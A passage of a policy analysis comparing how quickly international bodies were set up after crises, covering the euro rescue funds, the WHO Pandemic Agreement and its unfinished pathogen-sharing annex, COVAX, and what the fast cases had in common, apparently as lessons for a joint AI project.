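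The Facility also provided the Mechanism's early staff. Facility employees spent more than a year preparing the documents for 8 October 2012, when the finance ministers met as the Mechanism's governors. The ministers worked through twelve items, including the Mechanism's internal rules, in barely an hour, according to ESM's *Financial milestone*. Facility employees ran the Mechanism until most of them transferred to it on 1 January 2013.

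It is harder to say how much the two funds did to end the crisis. On 26 July 2012, two months before the Mechanism existed, Mario Draghi, by then the ECB's president, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and markets calmed at once. The ESM history gives the rescue funds some of the credit, because the ECB later said it would buy a country's bonds only if that country had a programme with one of the funds. The claim is fair, although the ESM has an interest in making it. The ECB has never bought a bond under that plan.

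A temporary company can therefore keep operating after its deadline. The Facility could not sign new loan agreements after 30 June 2013, but it still collects repayments on the old ones, some of which run for decades. Its auditors were still reporting on it at the end of 2020 (EFSF's *Financial Statements, Management Report and Independent Auditor's Report*).

Founders of a joint AI project could also set up a company whose bonds governments guarantee. The company could sign contracts for data centres within weeks and raise money before governments paid in any capital. The guarantors would run a greater risk than the Facility's did, because the Facility lent to governments that had promised to repay, whereas an AI project would have to earn the money to repay its bonds. A dozen people could run the Facility because a debt agency and a public bank did much of the work. An AI laboratory would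 find it harder to rely on existing public bodies in this way.

### The reform that Italy has not ratified

The Mechanism's governments have had much less success in changing its treaty. They agreed on a reform on 30 November 2020 and signed it on 27 January and 8 February 2021. It would let the Mechanism lend to the Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay into and which helps to restructure or close failing banks. This credit line, known as the backstop, would be worth about 80 billion euros and was supposed to be available from 1 January 2022 (Eunews' *Pierrakakis pushes for the banking union, which hinges on the ESM* (2026)). The governors could not use Article 19 to create the backstop, because the original treaty lets the Mechanism support only its member countries. The reform would also change the conditions for some loans and the voting rules for restructuring government bonds.

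Every member must ratify the reform, and only Italy has not. Its Chamber of Deputies voted against ratification in December 2023. Opponents there object to the conditions attached to the Mechanism's loans, and some fear that the new bond rules would make it easier to impose losses on holders of Italian debt. Supporters reply that Italy would not have to borrow from the Mechanism, and that the backstop would protect Italian savers too.

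Italy could have blocked the reform even under a 90 per cent threshold, since it holds almost 18 per cent of the capital. It ratified the original treaty in 2012, when its government was paying about 6 per cent to borrow for ten years and might have needed the Mechanism itself. No comparable emergency has pressed Italy to ratify the reform. No bank failure has exhausted the resolution fund, and the Mechanism can still lend under the old treaty, so Italy loses little by delaying.

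Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Greek finance minister who chairs the meetings of euro finance ministers, made the same point about the old treaty in June 2026 and called Italy's failure to ratify a missed opportunity (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mes*). He appealed to Italy again in September. On 9 November the Mechanism's managing director, Pierre Gramegna, said again that the reform needed to be ratified, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported no sign that Italy intended to ratify it. By then the reform had been waiting for five years and nine months, more than twice as long as the euro countries took to go from the weekend in Brussels to the Mechanism's first loan.

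## The WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2020 to 2026

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a treaty on preventing pandemics and on sharing vaccines, medicines and tests when one breaks out. Governments negotiated it in the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. They adopted the main text in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 began to spread, but left an annex for later. In mid-November 2026 they were still negotiating the annex, so they could not yet sign or ratify the agreement.

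### Five years to a text

On 30 January 2020 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, declared the COVID-19 outbreak a public health emergency of international concern, then the highest alert under WHO's rules. This section uses that date as the trigger. Counting from 11 March, when he first called the outbreak a pandemic, would shorten every figure below by about six weeks.

On 30 March 2021 more than twenty heads of state and government, together with Tedros, published an article calling for a pandemic treaty. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign it. European governments wanted a binding treaty, while the United States preferred to amend WHO's existing health rules. On 1 December 2021 the World Health Assembly compromised by setting up a body to negotiate a "convention, agreement or other international instrument", which left open whether the result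 would be binding. This was the first decision by WHO's member states as a whole, so it counts as the commitment, although it committed them only to negotiate.

The negotiators missed their deadline of the May 2024 Assembly, which gave them up to another year. They agreed on a text on 16 April 2025 (WHO 2025). One of the last disputes was over whether companies would have to share manufacturing know-how with poorer countries. The negotiators settled on transfers "as mutually agreed", with a footnote defining this as willingly.

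Slovakia, whose prime minister opposed the treaty, insisted on a vote. In committee on 19 May 2025, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran. *World Health Assembly 78*, a report by the campaign network People's Health Movement, gives the same count. The other 59 members, including the United States, did not vote. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

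### Why nobody can sign it

Under Article 31, the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. The Assembly repeated this condition in its adopting resolution (WHO, 2025). Sixty states must then ratify the agreement, according to PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas (*World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). It enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification.

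The annex is to set up a system for "pathogen access and benefit sharing". Countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and their genetic sequences, for laboratories and companies elsewhere to study. Companies that used this material to make vaccines, treatments or tests would contribute something in return. Article 12 of the main text already sets the largest contribution. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO about 20 per cent of its output as it was produced, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The annex has to define a participating manufacturer and specify what a company must sign before it receives a sample or a sequence.

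Making signature wait for an annex is "an uncommon feature in international law", according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026). Poorer countries probably had the most to gain from the wait. The main text asks governments to watch for outbreaks and report on their preparations, which rich countries wanted. If the main text had taken effect first, rich countries would have had less reason to finish the annex on sharing vaccines.

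The founders of the United Nations left the Security Council's troops to later agreements that were never made. The health negotiators made sure that nobody could shelve the annex in this way by making the rest of the agreement wait for it. In September 2026, Americo Zampetti, the European Union's chief negotiator, complained to members of the European Parliament that the annex was holding the whole agreement "hostage", according to Sassmannshausen and Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*.

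A working group on the annex first met in July 2025 and was due to report to the Assembly of May 2026. It missed that deadline too, and the Assembly extended the talks by a year. The EU's members acknowledged in a statement to that Assembly, *WHA79* (2026), that the memory of COVID-19 "may be fading". WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), issued from Geneva and Brasília on 15 June, urged leaders to help finish the annex, and the UN General Assembly called for the same in the autumn.

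The working group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026, almost eighteen months after the main text was adopted, with the annex unfinished. The members restated their aim of completing it for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They reported significant progress and planned three more sessions for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

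Ratification would take further time. WHO's only earlier treaty of this kind, the tobacco convention, needed forty ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. If governments adopt the annex in May 2027 and then ratify as quickly, the agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the emergency declaration. At the median pace of environmental treaties, it would take effect in late 2031. The 124 votes of 2025 are twice the number of ratifications needed, but it is much easier for a government to vote in Geneva than to pass a bill in its parliament.

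### The vaccine scheme of 2020

Governments did build something quickly for this pandemic. On 24 April 2020, twelve weeks after the emergency declaration, WHO and several partners launched a joint effort on tests, treatments and vaccines. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, was meant to pool money from participating governments, order many candidate vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and share out the successful ones by population. Donors would pay for the doses for 92 poorer economies.

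COVAX did not need a treaty or a new legal body. Gavi, a Swiss foundation that had been paying for vaccines in poor countries since 2000, signed the contracts, and UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, handled much of the buying and shipping. COVAX's first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than thirteen months after the trigger.

The scheme then ran short of vaccine. Rich governments had ordered most of the early doses directly from the makers, and COVAX was relying on one Indian manufacturer for many of its doses. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government stopped large exports for months. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of that year but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022. By then about two-thirds of people in high-income countries had completed their first course of vaccination, against fewer than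 one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX closed at the end of 2023 after delivering almost 2 billion doses.

### What each side wants

Developing countries are negotiating the annex with this experience in mind. In November 2026, Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity alliance, said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity" (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

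Indonesia had fought over the same question before. Around the start of 2007 it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians could probably not afford. Four years later, the dispute led to a WHO framework for pandemic influenza. Companies that receive flu samples from WHO's network sign a standard contract, in which vaccine makers can promise, for example, to donate a tenth of their output in a pandemic. Standard contracts of this kind are therefore possible, but the flu framework deals with physical samples and covers one disease.

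About 100 low- and middle-income countries want benefit sharing to be mandatory, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement On Hold* (2026). In December 2025 more than 80 of them submitted draft standard contracts. Their other demands include subscriptions paid by manufacturers, compulsory technology transfer, and licences that let several producers make the same product, according to Sassmannshausen and Cullinan. They argue that the return must be fixed in advance because a country hands over its samples at once, while the vaccines come later if at all. In September 2026 Pakistan, speaking for WHO's eastern Mediterranean region, said that "goodwill assistance" could not replace the link between sharing samples and receiving benefits (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026).

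The European Union speaks for much of the other side, which includes other countries with large drug industries. It accepts contracts if companies can choose whether to sign them. In an early paper for the talks, it described the contracts as "both legally-binding and voluntarily concluded", and in a later draft it defined a participating manufacturer as one that had "willingly" signed with WHO. Zampetti called the developing countries' plan a "transactional approach" that was unlikely to produce good results. In the European view, the system's first purpose is to get a new virus to scientists fast, and every condition on access risks delaying them.

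Critics answer that a company could then take the material without signing anything. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, made this objection to the first EU proposal in *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025). Companies are not parties to a treaty, so a contract is the usual way to bind them directly. Indonesia also rejected the use of "transactional" as a criticism, and told the September meeting that there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know what each side had committed to.

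The two sides also disagree about when pathogen materials and benefits should be shared. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports growing agreement in the September round on the sequence of steps. The article was written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position. A country that detects a pathogen would assess the risk, notify WHO, release samples and sequences through approved institutions, and attach an identifier so that others could trace their use. Negotiators had not agreed on whether any of these steps would be legally required.

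Many richer countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Other governments want to assess the risk first, arguing that they may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody. They also want vaccines and treatments during smaller emergencies, while some richer countries would promise them only in a full pandemic. One delegate told Ramakrishnan's organisation that without contracts and early benefits, developing countries could not accept a duty to share.

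### Contracts and anonymous access

Genetic sequences cause more trouble than samples because a company can now design a vaccine without handling the virus. On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus online, where anyone could read it. Within two days, the American company Moderna and its government partners had settled the design of their vaccine.

In July 2026 each side put its system on paper, and Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, compares them. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data stay with the country or a regional centre. A user registers once, accepts the holder's terms, has the analysis run where the data are and takes away only the results. Manufacturers must also sign a contract with WHO that sets aside a tenth of their products as a donation and a tenth at cost. (The main text asks only for "affordable prices"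 on the second tenth.)

Under the EU's "hybrid" model, physical samples would go through a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, and each country would choose how to share. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), which sets out the model, offers three options under common rules and states that "no country is forced to share openly". Obligations would depend on the type of user and the seriousness of the emergency. A country could still put sequences in databases that people can use without identifying themselves.

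Opponents of anonymous access argue that it makes benefit sharing unworkable because nobody can bill an unknown user. Campaigners also make a security case in *IGWG6 CSO Letter to EU*, which points out that a European archive of genetic data already checks its users. The African proposal answers the objection that registration would slow research by citing a European network that answers queries across 22 countries in 5 to 30 minutes. That figure covers only the query. A company that had not signed the contract before the outbreak would also need time for its lawyers to review it.

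Supporters of the hybrid model reply that scientists already share sequences in many places and on different terms. During the 2026 outbreaks, researchers used the same database to post an Ebola sequence with restrictions on its use and a hantavirus sequence with none, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. Pakistan answers that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

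This seems the weakest point of the federated model, because a single open posting gives every company in the world the sequence. The hybrid model has much the same problem, since a manufacturer that can read a sequence anonymously has little commercial reason to volunteer a fifth of its output. Knowledge Ecology International therefore proposes that sequences circulate freely and that governments require any company that wants to sell a pandemic product to show a binding agreement with WHO. Companies could not avoid this requirement by getting the data elsewhere. It would work only if the governments of large markets enforced it, and the United States, the largest market, has left WHO.

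Contracts alone would not have been enough for COVAX in 2021 either. Gavi had an agreement with its Indian supplier, but the Indian government's export restrictions still stopped the doses. A company's pledge to WHO likewise depends on whether the government of the country where the vaccine is made allows its export.

### A fund and a change to the rules

The Pandemic Fund gives poorer countries grants for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. Finance ministers of the G20 backed the idea in April 2022, and the World Bank's board approved it on 30 June. This was quick because the Bank could hold the money in a trust fund, as it already did for other causes, so no parliament had to ratify anything. The first grants, announced on 20 July 2023, gave 37 countries a total of 338 million dollars, far less than the additional 10 billion dollars or so a year in international funding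 that WHO and the World Bank had estimated was needed to prepare properly.

The International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks, are binding law but can be changed without sixty ratifications. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations on a few subjects, including the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member by default, unless it rejects them or enters a reservation by a deadline.

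The Assembly set up a working group on amendments in May 2022, and members submitted more than 300 proposals. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, at the same meeting that had to extend the talks on the Pandemic Agreement. States had ten months from formal notice to object, and the amendments took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and commit members to work together on access to health products and finance, but they do not set how much any company must contribute.

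| Stage | Pandemic Agreement | COVAX | Pandemic Fund | Amended Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 December 2021 (22) | 24 April 2020 (3) | April 2022 (27) | May 2022 (28) |
| Founding text | 20 May 2025, without the annex (64) | No single text | 30 June 2022 (29) | 1 June 2024 (52) |
| Legal start | None by November 2026 (81) | Used Gavi's legal status | September 2022 (31) | 19 September 2025 (68) |
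| First operation | None by November 2026 (81) | 24 February 2021 (13) | 20 July 2023 (42) | Requires a pandemic emergency |

The figures in brackets are months since 30 January 2020. The opt-out rule did not shorten the two years of negotiation before adoption, but it cut the wait that followed to less than sixteen months. WHO's members can use the rule because each had already accepted the treaty that provides for it, the WHO constitution, so states founding a new organisation could not use it to bring their founding treaty into force.

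### The United States leaves

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025. The same order ended American participation in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement, three months before the other countries agreed on the text. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. The United States also rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Its officials argued that the amendments threatened national control of health policy.

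The American departure cannot block the agreement, because any sixty ratifications are enough to bring it into force. Whether the negotiations went faster or slower without the Americans is less clear. They had resisted compulsory technology transfer, so the developing countries lost a strong opponent, but the EU has held much the same position since.

WHO has less money for its work under the agreement. The United States had been its largest contributor, and in May 2025 the members approved a budget of 4.2 billion dollars for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than first proposed. The annex is also less useful without the United States, which has the biggest drug market and many of the leading vaccine makers. An American company could still sign a contract with WHO, but the US government would have no duty under the agreement to let the promised doses leave the country.

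Meanwhile, in late 2025, the United States began signing health-aid agreements with individual African governments, and its drafts required them to share pathogen samples and sequences with it. A government that accepts such terms gives up some of the leverage that the African countries are trying to use together in Geneva.

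## What the fast cases had in common

The table lists five dates for each body and rule from the earlier sections, with the fastest first. Each lead time is the number of months from the latest plausible trigger to first operation.

| Body or rule | Trigger | Commitment | Founding text | Legal start | First operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | 11 Sep 2001 | 28 Sep 2001 | 28 Sep 2001 | 28 Sep 2001 | 27 Dec 2001 | 4 |
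| FATF rules on terrorist financing | 11 Sep 2001 | 6 Oct 2001 | 30 Oct 2001 | 30 Oct 2001 (not binding) | 1 Feb 2002 | 5 |
| Euro rescue company (the Facility) | 7 May 2010 | 10 May 2010 | 7 Jun 2010 | 7 Jun 2010 | 1 Feb 2011 | 9 |
| Financial Stability Board | 15 Sep 2008 | 2 Apr 2009 | 25 Sep 2009 | 28 Jan 2013 | 25 Sep 2009 | 12 |
| COVAX | 30 Jan 2020 | 24 Apr 2020 | None | Used Gavi's legal status | 24 Feb 2021 | 13 |
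| Financial Stability Forum | 2 Jul 1997 | 30 Oct 1998 | 20 Feb 1999 | None | 14 Apr 1999 | 21 |
| Relief administration (UNRRA) | 7 Dec 1941 | By 9 Nov 1943 | 9 Nov 1943 | 9 Nov 1943 | May 1944 | 29 |
| European Stability Mechanism | 7 May 2010 | Oct 2010 | 2 Feb 2012 | 27 Sep 2012 | Dec 2012 | 31 |
| Pandemic Fund | 30 Jan 2020 | Apr 2022 | 30 Jun 2022 | Sep 2022 | 20 Jul 2023 | 42 |
| United Nations (Security Council) | 7 Dec 1941 | 30 Oct 1943 | 25 Jun 1945 | 24 Oct 1945 | 30 Jan 1946 | 50 |
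| Basel III | 15 Sep 2008 | Jun 2009 | Dec 2010 | 2013 (EU and US law) | Jan 2014 | 64 |
| IMF | 7 Dec 1941 | 21 Apr 1944 | 22 Jul 1944 | 27 Dec 1945 | 8 May 1947 | 65 |
| IAEA | 12 Aug 1953 | 4 Dec 1954 | 23 Oct 1956 | 29 Jul 1957 | 1959 | 65 to 77 |
| International Energy Agency | 17 Oct 1973 | 13 Feb 1974 | 18 Nov 1974 | 15 Nov 1974 | Jan 1991 | 207 |
| Pandemic Agreement | 30 Jan 2020 | 1 Dec 2021 | 20 May 2025, without annex | None | None | 81 so far |
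| Chernobyl notification convention | 26 Apr 1986 | 21 May 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | Requires an accident | – |
| Amended Health Regulations | 30 Jan 2020 | May 2022 | 1 Jun 2024 | 19 Sep 2025 | Requires a pandemic emergency | – |

The first six took less than two years. The energy agency and the Chernobyl convention also count as fast, because both existed in law within thirteen months, and after that their main powers could be used only in an emergency. There are therefore eight fast cases and nine slow ones, but they come from only nine crises. The sorting also depends on which event counts as the trigger, since the IMF took almost sixteen years if counted from 1931.

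### Drafts written in advance

The most familiar explanation for speed is that somebody had a plan ready. It goes back to John Kingdon's 1984 book on how governments come to take up some problems and not others. In his account, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, problems compete for attention, specialists work on solutions, and the political mood shifts, all more or less independently. Occasionally a "policy window" lets someone join the three, usually a person who has been pushing a favourite solution for years, but most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that solutions may have to exist before politicians become interested, because attention often moves on before anyone can work out options from scratch.

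Four of the eight fast cases started from an existing text. Resolution 1373 reused the wording of existing treaties, the FATF added eight rules to its existing forty, the Financial Stability Board inherited the Financial Stability Forum's papers, and the IAEA's lawyers turned voluntary guidelines into two conventions within a month.

The Facility is evidence against the idea, because ministers rejected most of the one proposal they had and improvised the company overnight. They could use company law, but that is a draft only in a loose sense.

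Having a draft doesn't ensure speed either. Keynes wrote one three months before Pearl Harbor, and the IMF still took 65 months. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) recommends preparing treaties in advance, and gives the example of a 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty that cut the use of HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had a full draft of the amendment years before governments were willing to adopt it, though the draft probably did shorten the last stage.

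Kingdon's framework is hard to prove wrong, because researchers usually identify a policy window after a policy has been adopted. DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that scholars define its key terms inconsistently. They judged that only 334 of the 3,459 articles that cited the main texts between 2014 and 2022 had applied the framework.

### Few founders, or one that pays

Small groups founded several of the fast bodies. The G7 started both the FATF and the Forum, and sixteen governments owned the Facility. But the number of founders can't explain why the Facility took nine months to make its first loan and the Mechanism took 31, because nearly the same governments set up both during the same crisis, using some of the same officials. The IAEA's whole membership also moved quickly, adopting the Chernobyl conventions in five months.

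One rich member can pay for a new body, but the other members then have to wait for its legislature to act, as most governments waited for the US Congress over the IMF and the International Trade Organisation.

Small membership may also make an institution less likely to last. Gowan (2025) cites the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who counted 561 international organisations founded between 1815 and 2016 and found that two-fifths had closed. Those with many members survived better than those with few, and technical bodies survived better than security bodies. Small organisations may have had narrower jobs that ended, so the count doesn't prove that size helped the others survive.

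### An existing body to enlarge

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, argue that governments facing a new problem go through their options in a fixed order and stop at the first one that is good enough:

1. They use the obvious institution, as when a new virus goes to the WHO.
2. They select among several, as when a North American trade dispute could go to a regional panel or to the World Trade Organization.
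3. They change the basic rules of an institution, as EU members do when they revise their treaties.
4. They create a new one, which is rare and likeliest after a breakdown or a major crisis.

The reasoning is that officials have limited time and knowledge, so they don't compare every possible design. Searches that reach the last step should be slow. One example, though it did not follow a sudden crisis, is Egypt's Mixed Courts, which settled commercial disputes between people of different nationalities. Merchants were asking for such a system by the mid-nineteenth century, and the courts opened in 1876.

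The cases mostly fit the theory that building on an existing organisation is faster. Six of the eight fast ones used or enlarged something that already existed, while governments created the United Nations, the IMF, the IAEA and the Mechanism as new organisations. The Facility is again the exception, as a new body that lent money within nine months. The Pandemic Agreement is a worse problem for the theory. Its negotiators have been able to use a seventy-year-old organisation with staff, buildings and its own lawmaking procedure, but after 81 months they have no treaty in force.

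Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude, from interviews, desk research and three crises, that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions. After the 2008 banking collapse, governments mainly strengthened bodies they already had, such as central banks, finance ministries and the G20. Technical experts agreed on how the panic spread, and emergency powers let a few officials act quickly.

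Their second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and the world an estimated $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address. Britain then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies, but very little changed internationally, because no international body had authority over such attacks or a procedure ready. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack clarified which targets states consider off limits, but that effect looks modest, since a UN expert group had already worked out the main norms by 2015.

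The third case Wilkinson and colleagues examine is COVID-19, when governments mostly improvised. People disputed the virus's origin, politicians attacked the experts, and countries competed for vaccines. The WHO could not take charge, they say, because it was already weak and could not enforce anything.

That explanation defends the claim about existing institutions by narrowing it. The institution must also hold real power over whatever governments need done, and few institutions do before a crisis. The three cases are also too few to support the four conditions the authors draw from them: equal harm, existing capacity, agreement on the facts and concentrated authority. The 2008 response had all four and the COVID-19 response lacked most of them, so these cases can't show which condition mattered.

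Other researchers judge international organisations' performance in the pandemic less harshly. *Immune to COVID*, published in Global Policy, describes a study of 75 large ones. The study found that most kept working and some gained new tasks or powers. But it measured how organisations coped, which they can do well without their members agreeing to any new rule.

### A form that needs no ratification

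Seven of the eight fast cases started without waiting for any parliament to ratify a treaty, and no other condition fits the cases as closely. The exception, the Chernobyl convention, needed the consent of only three states, which they could give by signing rather than ratifying.

Informal bodies have become the usual way to do this. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) defines one as a group of states that meet regularly with a shared but non-binding purpose and no independent secretariat. The Financial Stability Board is a borderline case because it has a small secretariat. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) argues that states choose this form when they want speed or flexibility, need to guard their sovereignty or information, or face a crisis whose course they can't predict. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak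 and Snidal) counts 27 such bodies in 1990 and more than 140 since, while the number of formal organisations rose only from 320 to 340.

Avoiding ratification did not guarantee speed. The Pandemic Fund needed no treaty, but it took 42 months because governments took 27 months to back the idea. The relief administration and the amended Health Regulations also avoided ratification, but both were slow.

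Ratification took less of the lead time than people often assume. Among the four treaty organisations in the table that have started work, the wait between the final text and entry into force was 8 per cent of the lead time for the United Nations, 12 to 14 per cent for the IAEA, about 25 per cent for the Mechanism and 26 per cent for the IMF. Governments spent most of the rest deciding to act, bargaining over the text and setting up the new body. The Pandemic Agreement has not yet reached the ratification stage.

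Those percentages probably understate how much time a treaty adds, because negotiators bargain with their parliaments in mind. For two years before the Senate voted on the UN Charter, American officials shaped it to win the Senate's approval.

Governments may also choose a light form when the job is easy, in which case the easy job, rather than the form, explains the speed. The Facility is the best evidence against this explanation, because governments gave a company the hard job of lending to countries that investors had abandoned.

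### A shared danger without a quarrel over shares

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis helps most when it hurts all the major powers at once. The Chernobyl convention fits this pattern, since radioactive dust crossed borders and each government gained from early warning. The bank failures of 2008 fit fairly well too.

The European Financial Stability Facility, created during the euro crisis, was one of the quickest bodies to be set up, even though some countries needed loans that others would have to guarantee. The ministers avoided arguing over who would pay what by using an existing formula. According to Grahnlaw (2010), a blog that reported the decision, each government's guarantee was based on its share in the capital of the European Central Bank.

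COVID-19 endangered everyone, but countries still argued bitterly over vaccines because a dose given to one was not available to another. COVAX had a formula too, but rich governments bought vaccines outside it.

Another reason for the difference, according to Jupille and colleagues, is that governments bargain less hard when they can't foresee who will gain from an arrangement. In May 2010 the ministers hardly analysed the sum they were promising. The governments now negotiating in Geneva saw which countries went without vaccines in 2021, and are bargaining harder as a result.

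### Narrow powers or an end date

The notification convention requires little of governments beyond sharing information, and the Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal duties. Governments set up the Facility for three years and, at first, the FATF for only one. This fits the finding that treaties without an end date take about twice as long to negotiate.

Resolution 1373 contradicts the idea that the fast cases were fast because they imposed limited duties, since its duties were broad and had no end date. The governments that voted on it had little reason to fear it, and the others had no vote. The IAEA is also a counterexample, because its statute required little of its members and it still took more than five years to apply its first safeguards.

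End dates also tend to be extended or dropped. The FATF's members kept renewing its mandate and dropped the end date in 2019, and GATT, which was meant to be provisional, lasted 47 years. An end date may still make a government more willing to sign, but officials who know this history could reasonably doubt that it will hold.

### A danger still under way

In the fast cases, governments acted while the crisis was still under way. The euro ministers met while investors were selling. The IMF's planners finished its text during the war, but negotiators didn't finish the trade organisation's until three years after it ended, and the organisation was never created. Italy ratified the European Stability Mechanism's treaty when its own borrowing costs were dangerously high, but has not ratified the later reform in calmer years.

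The experts, however, began drafting the Chernobyl conventions in late July 1986, more than two months after the reactor fire was out. Governments signed the energy agreement eight months after the embargo on the United States ended, although oil was still expensive. In both cases, the memory of a recent crisis was apparently enough to make governments act.

A continuing danger can also slow the building of institutions, because the officials who would write the new rules are busy fighting it. Negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement began while COVID-19 was still killing many people, and they missed their first deadline. Bank regulators postponed the last part of Basel III by a year because of the pandemic.

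### Where the delay came back

Four of the fast cases legally bound governments. Resolution 1373 bound every UN member, the energy agency's members had agreed to share oil, the Chernobyl convention required its parties to report accidents, and the Facility's owners had to honour their guarantees. The Forum, the Board, the FATF and COVAX could not oblige any government to act, though the FATF could pressure some.

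In *Soft Pooling*, Abbott and Biersteker (2024) distinguish between states deciding together and states authorising an organisation to act for them. Informal bodies only let states decide together, so each government still has to carry out the decision at home, and delays often occur at that stage.

| Crisis | Quick step | Months since the trigger | More demanding step | Months since the trigger |
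|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Convention on reporting accidents in force | 6 | Convention on reactor safety in force | 126 |
| 11 September 2001 | First reports due under Resolution 1373 | 4 | All 191 members have reported | 22 |
| Lehman Brothers | Board issues standards on bankers' pay | 12 | Basel III capital rules begin to apply in the EU and the US | 64 |
| Euro crisis | Facility's first loan | 9 | Mechanism's first loan | 31 |
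| COVID-19 | COVAX's first delivery abroad | 13 | Pandemic Agreement in force | Over 81 |

Even these figures make some of the steps look more complete than they were. A report under Resolution 1373 did not prove that a government was complying, parts of Basel III have still not taken effect, and COVAX made its first delivery long before it had enough vaccine.

The Facility came closest to being both quick and strong, since it had real money and could refuse to lend to a government that rejected its conditions. It managed this because parliaments approved the guarantees within three months, under pressure that few other institutions have had. There was still some delay in 2011, when parliaments had to vote again to raise the sum.

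Starting with a weak body is often still the right choice, since many governments would otherwise have had nothing, but it can become a reason not to build a stronger one. Vabulas and Snidal point out that some governments may set up an informal body to prevent a formal one they would like less. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, suspects that many informal bodies are poorly suited to the problems they face.

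### Crises that produced no institution

The cases in the first table are there because they became well known. A fair test must also include crises after which governments built nothing, some of which met several of the conditions.

The plan to put atomic energy under international control is the most instructive failure. The commission that considered it had only twelve member governments and was part of an existing institution, the United Nations, and the danger grew throughout the talks. The commission still failed, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would act first. None of the seven conditions covers that problem, although the one about quarrels over shares comes close.

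Other crises ended in the same way. The currency collapse of the 1930s led to an agreement among three countries, but no institution until a world war intervened. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor produced no treaty on nuclear accidents, and WannaCry produced no international body. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves add climate change, where governments' promises have fallen well short of what the problem requires.

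Work done after one crisis can help in the next. The IAEA published guidelines on nuclear accidents in the years after Three Mile Island, and governments used them after Chernobyl. Similarly, the aviation security rules that followed the 2001 attacks came very quickly, but they dealt with issues officials had already debated after earlier disasters. Counting only from the latest crisis therefore leaves out some of the work.

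The idea that great crises bring great reforms is popular well beyond diplomacy, and it is increasingly common among aid workers, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian reform beyond the mega-crisis*. Many scholars of economic crises assume nearly the opposite, that governments in trouble turn inward and neglect cooperation. *Economic Crises and the Survival of International Organizations* (Haftel and Nadel, 2024) notes that hardly anyone has tested this assumption systematically. Iaydjiev's *Understanding Crisis-Induced Change in Global Governance*, which studies the diplomacy of 2008 and 2009, concludes that existing theories explain crisis-driven change badly because they treat deep uncertainty as calculable risk.

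The table's nine crises are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, which can combine in 128 ways even if each is simply present or absent. The most useful evidence comes from pairs of arrangements that responded to the same crisis, because they share a trigger and most of their governments. Three pairs stand out: the relief administration and the United Nations, the two kinds of Chernobyl convention, and the Facility and the Mechanism. Resolution 1373 and the terrorist-financing treaty are not such a pair, because governments had adopted the treaty almost two years before the attacks. In each of the three pairs, the arrangement that could take effect with few or no ratifications was faster. In at least the first two it also had the easier job, so the comparison suggests that the lighter legal form helped but doesn't show how many months it saved.

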